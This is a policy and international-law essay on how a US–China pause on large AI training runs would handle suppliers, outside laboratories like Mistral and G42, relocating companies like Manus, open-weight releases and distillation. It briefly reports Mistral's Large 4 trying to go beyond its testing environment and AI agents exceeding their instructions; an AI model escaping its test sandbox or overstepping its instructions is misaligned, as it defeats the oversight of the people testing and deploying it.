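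Whether the United States would answer for G42 matters a good deal to Beijing. Incorporating in Delaware would not change the result of the ultimate-parent test if G42 kept its headquarters in Abu Dhabi. If Microsoft bought a majority, G42's ultimate parent would be in Washington State, and under a strict rule the United States would answer for whatever G42 trained, including a model that the Emirati government had asked for. A majority spread across several American investors might leave G42 with no American parent at all. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held talks about selling a majority stake, but G42 has not agreed to a deal. The US government presumably wants an American G42 for security reasons, and may not have noticed that it could also become responsible for G42's breaches of a pause.

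### Whether licensing gives enough control

China could base an argument on the United States' own export rules. The November rule gives Washington some authority over chips already in foreign data centres, so the United States could hardly tell a tribunal that its influence ends on delivery.

That argument shows influence, but the attribution rule requires control over the training run. A licence lets a company have chips, but the company decides what to train. The same reasoning protects China against claims that rest only on its National Intelligence Law. WilmerHale's doubts about whether American law permits the rule on remote access weaken the argument further.

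Influence counts under the due-diligence rule, as it did in Serbia's case, and the licences a state grants can count too, as in the 2025 climate opinion. The United States has considerable influence over G42, which removed its Huawei equipment and gave up its ByteDance stake in 2024 under American pressure. Washington can also let G42's approval lapse, and the law exempts such rules from the usual notice and comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, adds that Washington may downgrade the export status of a country that tolerates evasion, and the UAE gained its better status only in July.

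All of these work better before a run than during one. Chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working for years after Washington stopped shipments. The United States should therefore answer for whom it approved, on what conditions, and what it did with the information it received. Making it answer for every operation the chips later perform goes too far. (The joint answerability of launching states is a poor model here, because a state can stop a rocket on its own launch pad, while a chip supplier may have done its part two years earlier.)

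### The objection that careful suppliers pay most

The United States would object that even this limited duty punishes supervision. A supplier that demands reports will sometimes fail to act on one, and a rival can then use that report to prove that it knew, while a supplier that sells to anyone and asks for no reports can plead ignorance. The objection would be right if the rule depended only on actual knowledge, because export ministries would then have good reason to stop supervising their buyers.

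The objection is much weaker if the pause sets a minimum for every supplier state, such as licensing large sales and requiring buyers to report runs above a stated size. A state that set no conditions would then be in breach on the day of the sale. China would have the same duty if Huawei sold chips to a Gulf government, though for now the clause would mostly affect the United States.

A strict rule for suppliers is harder to defend. Bresnick (2026) notes in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American companies design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centres. The United States would therefore answer for almost every forbidden run in an outside country, and for some in China. No American government is likely to agree to that. If one did, it would have reason to stop exporting chips. The Gulf states could not easily buy them elsewhere, because China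 cannot make enough advanced chips even for its own companies (Bresnick 2026). Beijing might welcome the result, which is another reason for Washington to refuse.

Leaving suppliers out would open a different gap, because American laboratories and Emirati institutions have close ties. OpenAI signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government and sovereign investors this autumn, and *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that regional funds are discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the state oil company ADNOC, G42 and OpenAI also announced a partnership to use AI in oil production. Nothing in these deals suggests a plan to evade a pause, but under one, an American laboratory that could not train a large model could send engineers to help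 G42 train one and then license the result. The developer would be Emirati, so a promise about American companies' own training runs would not cover it. Beijing would need a clause that also forbids members from letting their companies supply, staff or pay for such a run abroad.

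## Laboratories in countries outside the pause, and companies that move

A ban on helping foreign laboratories matters less when the laboratory needs little help. Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023 by former researchers from Google's DeepMind and Meta, is a likely example. Suppose the United States and China have joined a pause and France has not. If Mistral trains a model above the limit, neither member has broken a promise, but both have less reason to keep to the pause.

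The simplest answer is for France to join, as Finke assumes in his example, where every NATO country signs along with China. Mistral would probably lobby against it. Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*, reports that its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told CNBC that the company will not slow down and called the American safety debate a cover for his rivals' negligence. According to ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026), he blames bad design and supervision for some AI agents recently going beyond their instructions.

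### How far Mistral is from the frontier

Mistral previewed its Large 4 model on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The model has about a trillion parameters, of which roughly 52 billion are active at each step. Users may modify it and use it commercially, but they need a separate licence to sell access to it as a service.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives Mistral's Large 4 a score of 26 on an index that combines several benchmarks, according to its page *Mistral*. It gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 in late September. Mistral's own documentation also puts Chinese open-weight models ahead of Large 4, so both pause members would start with better models than the outsider. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reports that Mistral said in October it was still training the model and saw "no signs of saturation". But the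 preview had scored 25, only one point less than the full release.

It is harder to say whether Large 4 would have broken the pause. Mensch says only that training it took a fraction of the computing some competitors used. Mistral trained its predecessor, Large 3, on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which are about as fast as the H100. At 40 percent of peak speed, that cluster would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 10 days and 10²⁵ in about 98, so even the older cluster could pass the limit in one long run. European law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP and requires its developer to notify the European Commission. news.at found no classification of Large 4 in Mistral's documents, but European officials may know how much computing it took, while the American and Chinese governments would have to guess.

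If the members mainly fear falling behind, the size of the gap matters less than how long they would need to restart. Under Finke's four-month notice period, a member that trained for 100 days once the notice expired would have a new model a little over seven months after giving notice. It would therefore want to give notice while the outside laboratory was still about seven months behind. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months. Mistral also trails the best Chinese open models, so it is probably more than seven months behind the American laboratories, and the members could tolerate it for now.

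That margin would shrink during a pause even if Mistral only kept its present pace. If it began 18 months behind and the members' models did not improve, at that pace it would reach the seven-month mark after 11 months. The members' models would improve somewhat under the cap, so Mistral would take a little longer.

Published scores would be a poor way to measure the gap. Mistral says Large 4 solved 93 percent of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused parts of the task. A clause that compared those numbers would have put Mistral far ahead of the American laboratories. Negotiators would need tests of what a model can do with its refusals removed. Both governments could run them on Large 4 without French cooperation, because its weights are public. It would be much harder to get American laboratories to give Chinese testers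 unrestricted versions of their models.

If the members fear the models themselves, the gap is the wrong measure, because a model can be well behind the best ones and still be dangerous. Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, told Reuters that Large 4 had tried to go beyond its testing environment, and that the company had expected and prevented this, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*. Members who fear the models would want a fixed limit on ability, but their own laboratories would already have passed any limit that Large 4 reached.

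### Whether American money and chips make Mistral American

In September Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung led the round, with a European Union fund and the investment firm PSG Equity. American investors included Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia, Salesforce's venture arm and funds that BlackRock manages, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026) reports that the Dutch firm ASML bought 11 percent for €1.3 billion in 2025.

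No American investor appears to control the company, so it is French under the ultimate-parent test, and the United States would not answer for it even under a strict rule. The American shareholders are also private parties, so their stakes would not help China prove that the United States had directed the training.

The chips give Washington more influence. Mistral borrowed $830 million this year for a data centre near Paris with Nvidia chips and committed €1.2 billion to another in Sweden. It still rents some computing power, but Mensch told reporters that "the plan is to fully rely on capacity that we are building ourselves", according to Mint's *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet*. American leverage is therefore greatest before the chips are delivered, as with those in Abu Dhabi.

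Washington would also need other governments to make a chip embargo last. ASML, which makes chip machinery, and Samsung, which MIRI lists among the three firms that dominate the market for the memory that advanced chips need, both own part of Mistral. The Dutch and South Korean governments would have to help cut off chips to a company in which their own leading firms had invested.

### Manus and the five links

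Companies can also leave a member state for an outside country. Butterfly Effect, which had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, released the AI agent Manus in March 2025. It then raised $75 million in a round led by the American firm Benchmark, closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff there and moved to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) explains that re-incorporating the parent company in Singapore got around American limits on investing in Chinese AI firms.

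Meta bought Manus at the end of December for more than $2 billion. Chinese regulators began a review in January, and in March they barred two of the co-founders from leaving the country, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited foreign investment in Manus and required the parties "to cancel the acquisition transaction".

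Meta and Manus complied with China's order. Lee (2026), in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, reports that by June Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus. On 11 August Manus told its users that it was becoming independent again "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world". It did not name those requirements, but said it would delete some users' data from 29 December, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). It is less clear who owns Manus now. In April the Financial Times mentioned a new buyer or the former investors as possibilities.

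At the start of 2026 a lawyer could have tied the company to any of three states.

| Link | Where it pointed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | China | Two of them were within reach of a Chinese travel ban |
| Staff | Singapore | The core team had moved there |
| Code | China | The company released the first version before it moved |
| Ownership | United States | Meta had bought the company |
| Registered seat | Singapore | The parent had re-incorporated there |

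The ultimate-parent test picks one state, but for Manus that state changed three times in about a year. The company was Chinese until it moved in the summer of 2025, then Singaporean, then American from late December, and by August 2026 apparently Singaporean again. Manus mostly built on other companies' models, but if it had been training large models under a pause between the United States and China, China would have answered for a training run in June 2025, the United States for one in January 2026, and nobody for one in between.

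A pause needs a rule for companies that move abroad. The old home state could remain responsible for a fixed period, say two years, but it would then answer for a company whose offices it could no longer search. A better rule would make the state control the departure itself, because a company sends weights or code abroad from home, where the state can require a licence. China already had such powers, and it investigated whether Meta's deal for the AI startup Manus broke its export-control and technology-transfer laws, according to Small (2026), in *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*.

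A pause could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on citizens abroad, so that it would still bind a Chinese engineer working in Singapore. MIRI would go further and warn researchers that they risk arrest even after moving to a country outside the pause. But a state's responsibility for staff abroad should not extend beyond its own citizens. If a person's training or former employer counted, the United States would answer for Mistral, whose founders gained much of their experience at American companies.

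In November China denounced the American chip rules as long-arm jurisdiction, which is hard to reconcile with its own earlier decision to undo an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one. If China joined a pause, it could no longer convincingly claim that a company that had moved to Singapore was beyond its reach, at least while the founders still travelled to China.

### Answering only for help

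A pause can take one of three positions on outside countries. Under the narrowest, members are responsible only if they help an outside laboratory exceed the limit. The advantage is that every member can keep this promise through its own conduct. If France stayed outside the pause, the United States could decide whether to license chips for Mistral, but not what the French parliament allows. A state might reasonably refuse to sign if a decision in Paris could put it in breach.

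Existing law's rule on helping another state does not fit this case. Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state is responsible if it "aids or assists another State in the commission of an internationally wrongful act". The helping state must know the circumstances of the act, and the act must be one that would be wrongful if the helping state committed it. The Commission adds in its commentary that the help must be meant to facilitate the act and must actually do so. If one state knowingly lends its airfield for another's unlawful bombing raid, both are responsible.

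Article 16 applies only if the helped state has broken an obligation of its own. France, like the UAE in the Gulf example, has promised nothing, so it has committed no breach in which the United States could be complicit. If Britain were a member and its government ordered a run above the limit, American help with that run would fall under Article 16.

The pause therefore has to forbid the help directly. In the NPT, the nuclear powers promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", so a breach does not depend on what the recipient has signed. A similar clause would ban supplying chips, money, staff or unpublished weights for any run above the limit, anywhere. As in the Gulf, it would also have to cover help from members' companies, since Nvidia, not the American government, sells to Mistral and owns shares in it.

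Members would find it hard to decide whether a sale counts as help when the seller does not know what the buyer will train. Mistral, for example, may train a forbidden model next year on chips that Nvidia lawfully sold it for other work. Requiring sellers to ask before large sales would settle most such cases. Even a perfect ban would not stop a laboratory that already had enough chips, and the other member could then rely only on whatever exit clause it had negotiated.

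### A duty to use leverage

A more demanding position would require members to use their influence to stop training runs in countries outside the pause. This fits the purpose of a pause better if the danger comes from the model, since a model trained in Paris would be no safer than one trained in California. The United States and China also have the most influence over those countries. Without such a duty, each would be tempted to overlook laboratories in its friends' countries while complaining about those in countries friendly to the other.

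The duty has a precedent in the Bosnian genocide case, where the International Court of Justice held that Serbia's obligation to act depended on how much influence it had over the killers. But the court also said that a state may act only within the limits of international law. The United States could refuse to sell chips to France, but it could not arm a French opposition group, because the court ruled against it over that kind of intervention in Nicaragua.

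Manus is the best recent evidence that leverage can work, though slowly. Beijing forced the reversal of a completed deal between two foreign companies, but 106 days passed between its order and the note to users. A 100-day training run begun on the day of the order would have finished before the note went out. Beijing also had unusually strong leverage because two of the founders were in China. Washington has no comparable leverage over Mensch.

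Pressure can also backfire. This summer the Trump administration, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to disable access to its most advanced models for all foreign nationals. The Straits Times reports that the order added to European fears of depending on American AI, and these fears help Mistral win customers. Mensch also argues against this dependence, telling France Inter, according to ABC Color, "If we don't produce this technology, we will have to import it." If Washington cut off chips as well, European governments might spend more on their own laboratories.

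Compliance would also be hard to judge. If the United States called the French government twice about a laboratory in France and then gave up, China would call that a breach, and the United States would say that doing more would not have helped. The International Court of Justice did not accept that excuse from Serbia in 2007. Negotiators could avoid some of the disagreement by listing the required steps, such as withholding chips and banning imports of the resulting model, and leaving anything further to each government. The United States would still bear most of the burden, since it has more chips to withhold and more allies with laboratories.

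### An outside breakthrough as a no-fault trigger

Under the third position, nobody answers for the outside laboratory, but its progress changes the pause. Both members paused on the assumption that together they controlled the frontier, which is no longer true once a laboratory in France can match them. A member that can respond lawfully does not need to invent a breach by its rival. Governments might also sign more readily if they knew a third country could not overtake them while they waited.

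When a company outside the pause trains a model past the pause's limit, both governments should test the model, and the cap should move only if the model comes close to their own best ones. If passing the limit were enough, a company with less than half the American score could end the agreement almost at will, since Mistral's 2025 cluster could pass 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over three months.

A member could also arrange its own release from the pause through a friendly country. Suppose the United States wants to leave the pause but does not want to be the government that ended it. It approves a large shipment of chips to France, lets American engineers take jobs in Paris and prepares its own data centres. When the French model passes the test, the trigger releases both members, but only the United States is ready. China could do something similar by letting a company like Manus move to Singapore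 with its code. Under such a clause, blocking the move would have been against China's interest if it wanted to leave the pause.

Companies would have the same temptation. Finke expects businesses with a stake in frontier AI to try to meet whatever condition relaxes the limits, regardless of the condition's purpose. Nvidia owns part of Mistral and would presumably sell more chips if a pause ended.

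Article 16 is only a partial answer, because it would cover a member that used another bound state to break the limit, but a government planning an exit would choose a country that had promised nothing. The Vienna Convention is more relevant, because it bars a state from relying on a fundamental change of circumstances that results from its own breach. But supplying chips to France is a breach only if the pause forbids it. A ban on such help would make it unlawful and, if the trigger clause copied the Vienna rule, would stop the member that gave the help from using the exit.

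A milder trigger would further reduce the temptation to engineer a breakthrough. If a French model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP matched the members' best model, the cap could rise to that level for both members, and no higher. A member that engineered the breakthrough would then gain only one larger training run, and its rival would be allowed the same.

Proof would still be a problem, as it was for Bosnia, because the member that gave the help would hold the evidence. But a member that wants to resume training would have to invoke the trigger, and negotiators could require it first to disclose its chip licences, public payments and known staff transfers to the laboratory concerned. If it refused, it would remain under the old cap while the other member moved to the new one.

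## Open-weight releases

If a company inside the pause publishes a strong model, a laboratory outside it can catch up without a member state's chips or engineers. Publishing is also harder for a government to police than training, because a long training run gives officials weeks to find the data centre and cut the power, whereas a company can publish a model in an afternoon. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a 2-terabyte file, which a one-gigabit-per-second line can send in about four and a half hours.

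A developer cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them. In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on the message board 4chan. Meta's takedown requests did not get rid of the copies. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a company selling access to a closed model can watch for misuse, ban customers and withdraw the model, but permanently loses these options if it publishes the weights. The people who download them may live in any country, including ones that have not promised to pause, and the developer's government normally does not know who they are.

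### The open models of 2026 and how far they trail

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis index. In September, Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, just ahead of GLM-5.3 (45), from the Beijing company Z.ai, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 (44), whose place of training is unknown. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026).

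There are fewer American examples. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Meta, which had kept its Muse Spark model closed, released the open-weight Muse Glimmer a year later. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for lower American barriers to open models.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has measured how far open models lag behind the leading ones, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. On average that date was four months earlier, and the gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it was released in April, five months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5.

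The test favors open models because it counts one as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5 percent of resampled data sets. With a stricter test, the lag grows to six months. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that closed laboratories don't always release their best models. The period ended before Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra, so the figure dates from the spring. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a separate test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture.

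AISI measured only cyber skills. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and also tested it on simulated networks. On the short tasks GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks and did worse on the long attack, but a long run cost about $1.19, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5. For most of 2025 AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

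These results don't cover biology or persuasion, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI also cautions that the results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April. Early evidence suggests that the jump is hard to repeat. The Decoder reported that British and American government testers found Kimi K3 better at attacking software than any earlier open model, but far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

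As with Mistral, these lags would shrink during a pause, and much of the catching up could be lawful. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, under the invented case's limit of 10²⁵, and the model scored within two points of GPT-5. Epoch guesses that GPT-5 took more than ten times as much computing, though it labels that figure speculative.

### Washington drops its control on weights as Beijing drafts one

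The US government first controlled the export of model weights in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, to any country. The bureau reasoned that the weights are the part worth stealing, since outsiders can often read about a model's design or work it out. It worried that weights stored abroad might reach China, and that a model trained on chemical or biological data could help amateurs build weapons.

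The rule did not cover open weights, even though China can get a published model faster than it can steal one. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open model, since controlling them would have achieved little. A strong enough open model from China could therefore have ended the controls on weaker American closed models.

Companies never had to comply. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the remote access rule of 19 November 2026 formally removed the entry for weights from the control list, according to Morrison Foerster. The US government can still act quickly. In the summer it barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models, though the Commerce Department withdrew the order within weeks, according to a Shenzhen trade bulletin. But that order concerned access to closed models, and no general American rule now stops a company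 from publishing the weights of a model it has trained.

Chinese policy is moving the other way, but not far yet. In July, Xi Jinping called for the world to "encourage open source", and some observers took this as settling China's position. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, pointed out that the next heading in Xi's speech was about security and control, and that Beijing habitually insists on these alongside openness. On 16 October the Commerce Ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of exports that are banned or need permission.

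According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or training methods of a large model that meets any one of three thresholds: 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety. Other reports add that the model must have been trained on "important data", which Chinese regulators define by the harm a leak could do. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵. Only four had 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3. Most models that needed a licence would therefore need it because of their parameter count or ranking.

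Yet Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the ministry would license open releases automatically and that technology already in the public domain would stay outside the controls. Until the list is final, companies must register before they export. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, relaying an account run by the state broadcaster, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and completed open releases within a week. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a demonstration that Beijing could stop the releases. That seems right, because officials could turn an automatic licence into a refusal without a new law.

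Companies seem to have become more cautious in response. Ding and Anderson reported in November, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, that Alibaba had released its newest Qwen model without its weights and that Tencent and Moonshot had cut back the offensive cyber skills of theirs. On 3 December DeepSeek published a release policy, which 刘 (2026) describes in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. The policy compares each new model with existing ones. A model weaker than the best open model can be released after ordinary safety checks. A stronger one needs the approval of an internal committee, and one that matches the best closed models must also show a wide margin of safety. Before publishing any model, DeepSeek tests it without the filters that protect its own website, since users who download the weights won't have them.

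### When a release is a breach, and for how long

Under Article 14 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility, a completed breach happens at the moment of the act, "even if its effects continue", while a continuing breach lasts as long as the act does. The International Law Commission's examples of continuing breaches include unlawfully detaining a foreign official and keeping a law in force that a treaty forbids. Taking someone's property is normally a completed breach once the title passes, even though the former owner's loss continues.

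Training above a limit is a continuing breach. In the domestic case, the breach starts on day 29, when the run passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and lasts until the chips stop, so B can demand that A stop it. Publication looks more like the taking of property, a completed act with lasting effects. The upload is soon over, and everything that follows, including every later download, is an effect of it.

B's remedies depend on whether the breach is continuing or completed. A state must stop a continuing breach, and B may use countermeasures to make it do so. After a completed breach, B can only seek reparation or suspend the pause. It's hard to say what reparation for a published model would be, since money can't retrieve it and B's own companies have it too.

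Negotiators can change part of this with their choice of verb. If members promise that their companies will not "make available" a forbidden model, the breach continues while the company keeps the file on its own page, and A has a duty to get it taken down. Removal helps most in the first hours, before many people have copied the file. Domestic courts have disagreed about when and where online material is published. American courts generally treat a posting as one publication on the day it goes up, while Australia's High Court held in 2002 that an article is published wherever a reader downloads it. A pause that leaves "publish" undefined would invite the same dispute between governments.

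### Four releases under the four terms

Suppose the pause between A and B limits training runs to 10²⁵ FLOP and also forbids members' companies from publishing the weights of any model trained above that limit.

| Event | Attribution rule | Due-diligence rule | Strict rule | No-fault trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights published before the pause | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Useless, because the event has already happened |
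| Model trained before the pause, published during it | A, only if it directed the release | Depends on A's checks before the release | A, from the day of the upload | Applies if it covers releases |
| Foreign group trains published weights past the limit | The group's state, only if it directed the run | The group's home or host state, if it is a member | The same state | Applies if it counts earlier training |
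| Platform in B hosts a model from A | Neither, without state direction | B, once it knows; A, for the upload | A, and B if hosting counts | Applies if it covers releases |

Under Article 13 of the 2001 articles, a state cannot breach an obligation it does not yet have. So no state answers for weights that were already on the internet when the pause began, unless the pause also bans keeping or using them, as Miotti's draft would. ChinaTalk notes that the Chinese draft gives companies a reason to hurry out new releases, because whatever is public when the rule takes effect stays free. Talks about a pause would have the same effect on a larger scale, and a company could publish its best model the night before the pause began. The Vienna Convention would only partly prevent this. A state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose before it enters into force, so a ministry that urged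 companies to publish in the interval might put its state in breach, but a company acting alone would not. A cutoff date set when talks open would work better.

The second event is the hardest case. A company from state A lawfully finished training a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year before the pause, and it uploads the weights in the third month. If the pause limited only training, the upload would not breach it, and anyone could download a model well above the limit. Because the pause also bans publication, the upload is a breach, but it is the company's act, and A did not direct it.

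Whether A itself acted depends on its licensing system. If A were China, the company would have declared the release and the ministry would have licensed it automatically. Issuing the licence is an official act, so if the pause forbade members to authorise such releases, China would be in breach as soon as the licence was issued, and B would not need to attribute the company's upload to the state. If A were the United States, there would be no licence, and B would have to argue that Washington had failed to create any control. That is a due-diligence claim, and probably a good one. As with the fast runs in Malaysia and Abu Dhabi, a tribunal would judge either government on the controls it already had.

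Sometimes weights become public without the company deciding to release them, as with LLaMA. If an employee or a hacker posted them, A would have a fair defence, provided it had required companies to keep such weights secure and had checked that they did.

In the third event, someone downloads a lawful model and continues its training. Training Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so another 4.2 × 10²⁴ would bring it to the limit. A group with 1,000 H100s could do that in about four months at 40 percent of peak speed. Whether the group has breached the pause depends on whether the earlier training counts toward the limit. If each run counts separately, the group could stop at 4.2 × 10²⁴ and start again the next day, and no run would exceed the limit.

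If the training does count, the act belongs to the group, and the group's home or host state would have to answer for it if either has joined. That state could be B. B's own university might train a model from A past the limit, which would put B in breach even though A's company had the right to publish the model. A could hardly be blamed for the further training merely because its company made the original model. A wouldn't be complicit under Article 16 either, because it doesn't know who downloads the weights. If the group is in an outside country, no state answers for the training, and B can only rely on a trigger.

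People who only run the model have an even weaker connection to its publisher. Ding and Anderson cite a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that hackers used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Under the usual rules, those attacks are the hackers' acts. A limit on training would not cover the attacks either, because running a finished model is not training it.

The last event involves two countries in one release. Many developers upload their weights to Hugging Face, an American platform, and Alibaba runs a Chinese one called ModelScope. If a company from A posts a forbidden model on a platform in B, the upload is the company's act, but the hosting is the platform's and continues for as long as the file stays up. B has a duty that A does not, because B's police can order the file removed. If B complains about the release and its platform is still serving downloads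 days later, A will point this out.

A sensible term would borrow from American copyright law, which generally protects a platform from damages if it promptly removes infringing files after a notice. The state would answer for a platform that ignored the notice. A platform could also refuse very large models without waiting for a notice, because it can see the parameter count of anything people upload. It cannot see how much computing went into a model, which is one reason to prefer the Chinese draft's test of 2 trillion parameters for releases. But as ChinaTalk notes, developers choose the number of parameters and can stay just under the limit.

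The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that China's draft would count placing a covered model on servers abroad as an export, although customers abroad could still use the model over the internet. Beijing would then control the upload of a covered model's weights, whichever country the platform was in.

### Models copied through their answers

A developer can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. Chinese companies have been accused of doing it with American models, in violation of the sellers' terms.

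OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of this from DeepSeek. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with its Claude models. The evidence comes from Anthropic's own account records, so outsiders cannot easily check it, and Anthropic competes with all three companies. The numbers are specific enough to take seriously, but they don't show how much the copying helped.

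The Decoder's headline suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does so much worse than American models at breaking into software. One possible reason is that American companies restrict such requests, so a developer distilling their models would collect few answers to train on. If so, distillation passes on the abilities that a closed model's customers can use, and much less of those its maker restricts.

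A limit on training compute would barely restrict this copying. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, the total would be 32 billion tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. Training a model of V3's size once on the copied answers would take about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, below the 10²² at which monitoring begins under MIRI's draft. A pause would also give the copier a fixed target, because the frozen model would stop improving but continue to answer customers.

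When customers use paid access to copy a model, the American laboratory has in fact spread capability and been paid for it. Legally, though, the copying is the customer's act, and a laboratory whose customers lie about who they are looks more like a victim than a proliferator. That changes if the laboratory knows about the copying and keeps selling. BIS already presumes that a chip distributor knows of wrongdoing when a data centre won't identify its customers, and a pause could require the same care from companies that sell access to models above the limit. The home state would then be responsible if it failed to require identity checks or ignored a laboratory's report of mass copying.

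Unlike publishing weights, selling a model's answers is a continuing act that a government can order stopped, because the laboratory can close the accounts. China's position would depend on the text of the pause. A company that copies a model by training on its answers, but stays under the compute limit, has breached nothing, even under a strict rule. The United States would therefore need a separate ban on training with the answers of models above the limit. Proving a breach would mean comparing one company's logs with another company's training data, and neither government would want the other to see those.

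### Whether a stable pause needs a ban on releases

One argument for a ban is that if open models are four to seven months behind, a pause of a year or more gives their developers time to reach the level at which the leading developers stopped, and to release those capabilities to everyone. AISI treats the lag as time for people who defend computer networks to prepare, and says the window is short. A ban would also be unusually easy to check, because B could find a published model and download it without inspectors or spies.

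How much a release should worry B depends on why B joined the pause. If B mainly fears that A will get ahead, an open model from A is less alarming than a secret one, because B's engineers can download it the same day and A's company gives up its lead. The release could still hurt B, because a laboratory like Mistral could build on the model and overtake both members. If B fears the models themselves, publishing one is about the worst thing a company can do with it, because anyone can get a copy and the release can't be undone.

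Defenders of openness have good arguments, and AISI accepts several of them. Users can run an open model privately and adapt it, and its maker can't change their copy or switch it off. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, needs the weights. DeepSeek argues that openness also strengthens society's defences. Businesses in third countries have built on Chinese open models, and *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the uncertainty the draft controls have caused for Indian businesses. Openness would also help a pause, because either government can test an open model without the developer's cooperation, as with Mistral's Large 4.

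A ban on all open-weight releases would also affect China and the United States unevenly. Chinese companies have won customers' trust and a place in foreign markets by releasing their weights, while most of the leading American models are already closed. Beijing would see a general ban as a way of protecting American sales. Washington would find a ban harder to enforce than Beijing would, because it has just given up its only control on weights and a company told not to publish could sue under the First Amendment. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that computer source code is protected speech, but it is unclear whether that protection covers model weights, which people cannot read as they read source code.

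These objections are strong against a general ban but much weaker against one that covers only models above the limit. Most of the benefits AISI lists come from models that people can already download, and a ban on publishing models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP would not cover Kimi K2.5 or DeepSeek-V3.2. It would cover the largest Chinese models and most new American ones, including many that their developers never meant to publish.

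It is harder to draft rules for a model that stays under the limit but is still better than anything already public. DeepSeek's policy suggests comparing each new model with the best open one and reviewing it only if it is stronger. But each approved release raises the baseline for the next. After a dozen small steps, the best open model could match the frontier as it stood when the pause began, with no single release large enough to object to. Members who adopted this test would therefore have to fix the baseline on the date the pause began and raise it only by agreement.

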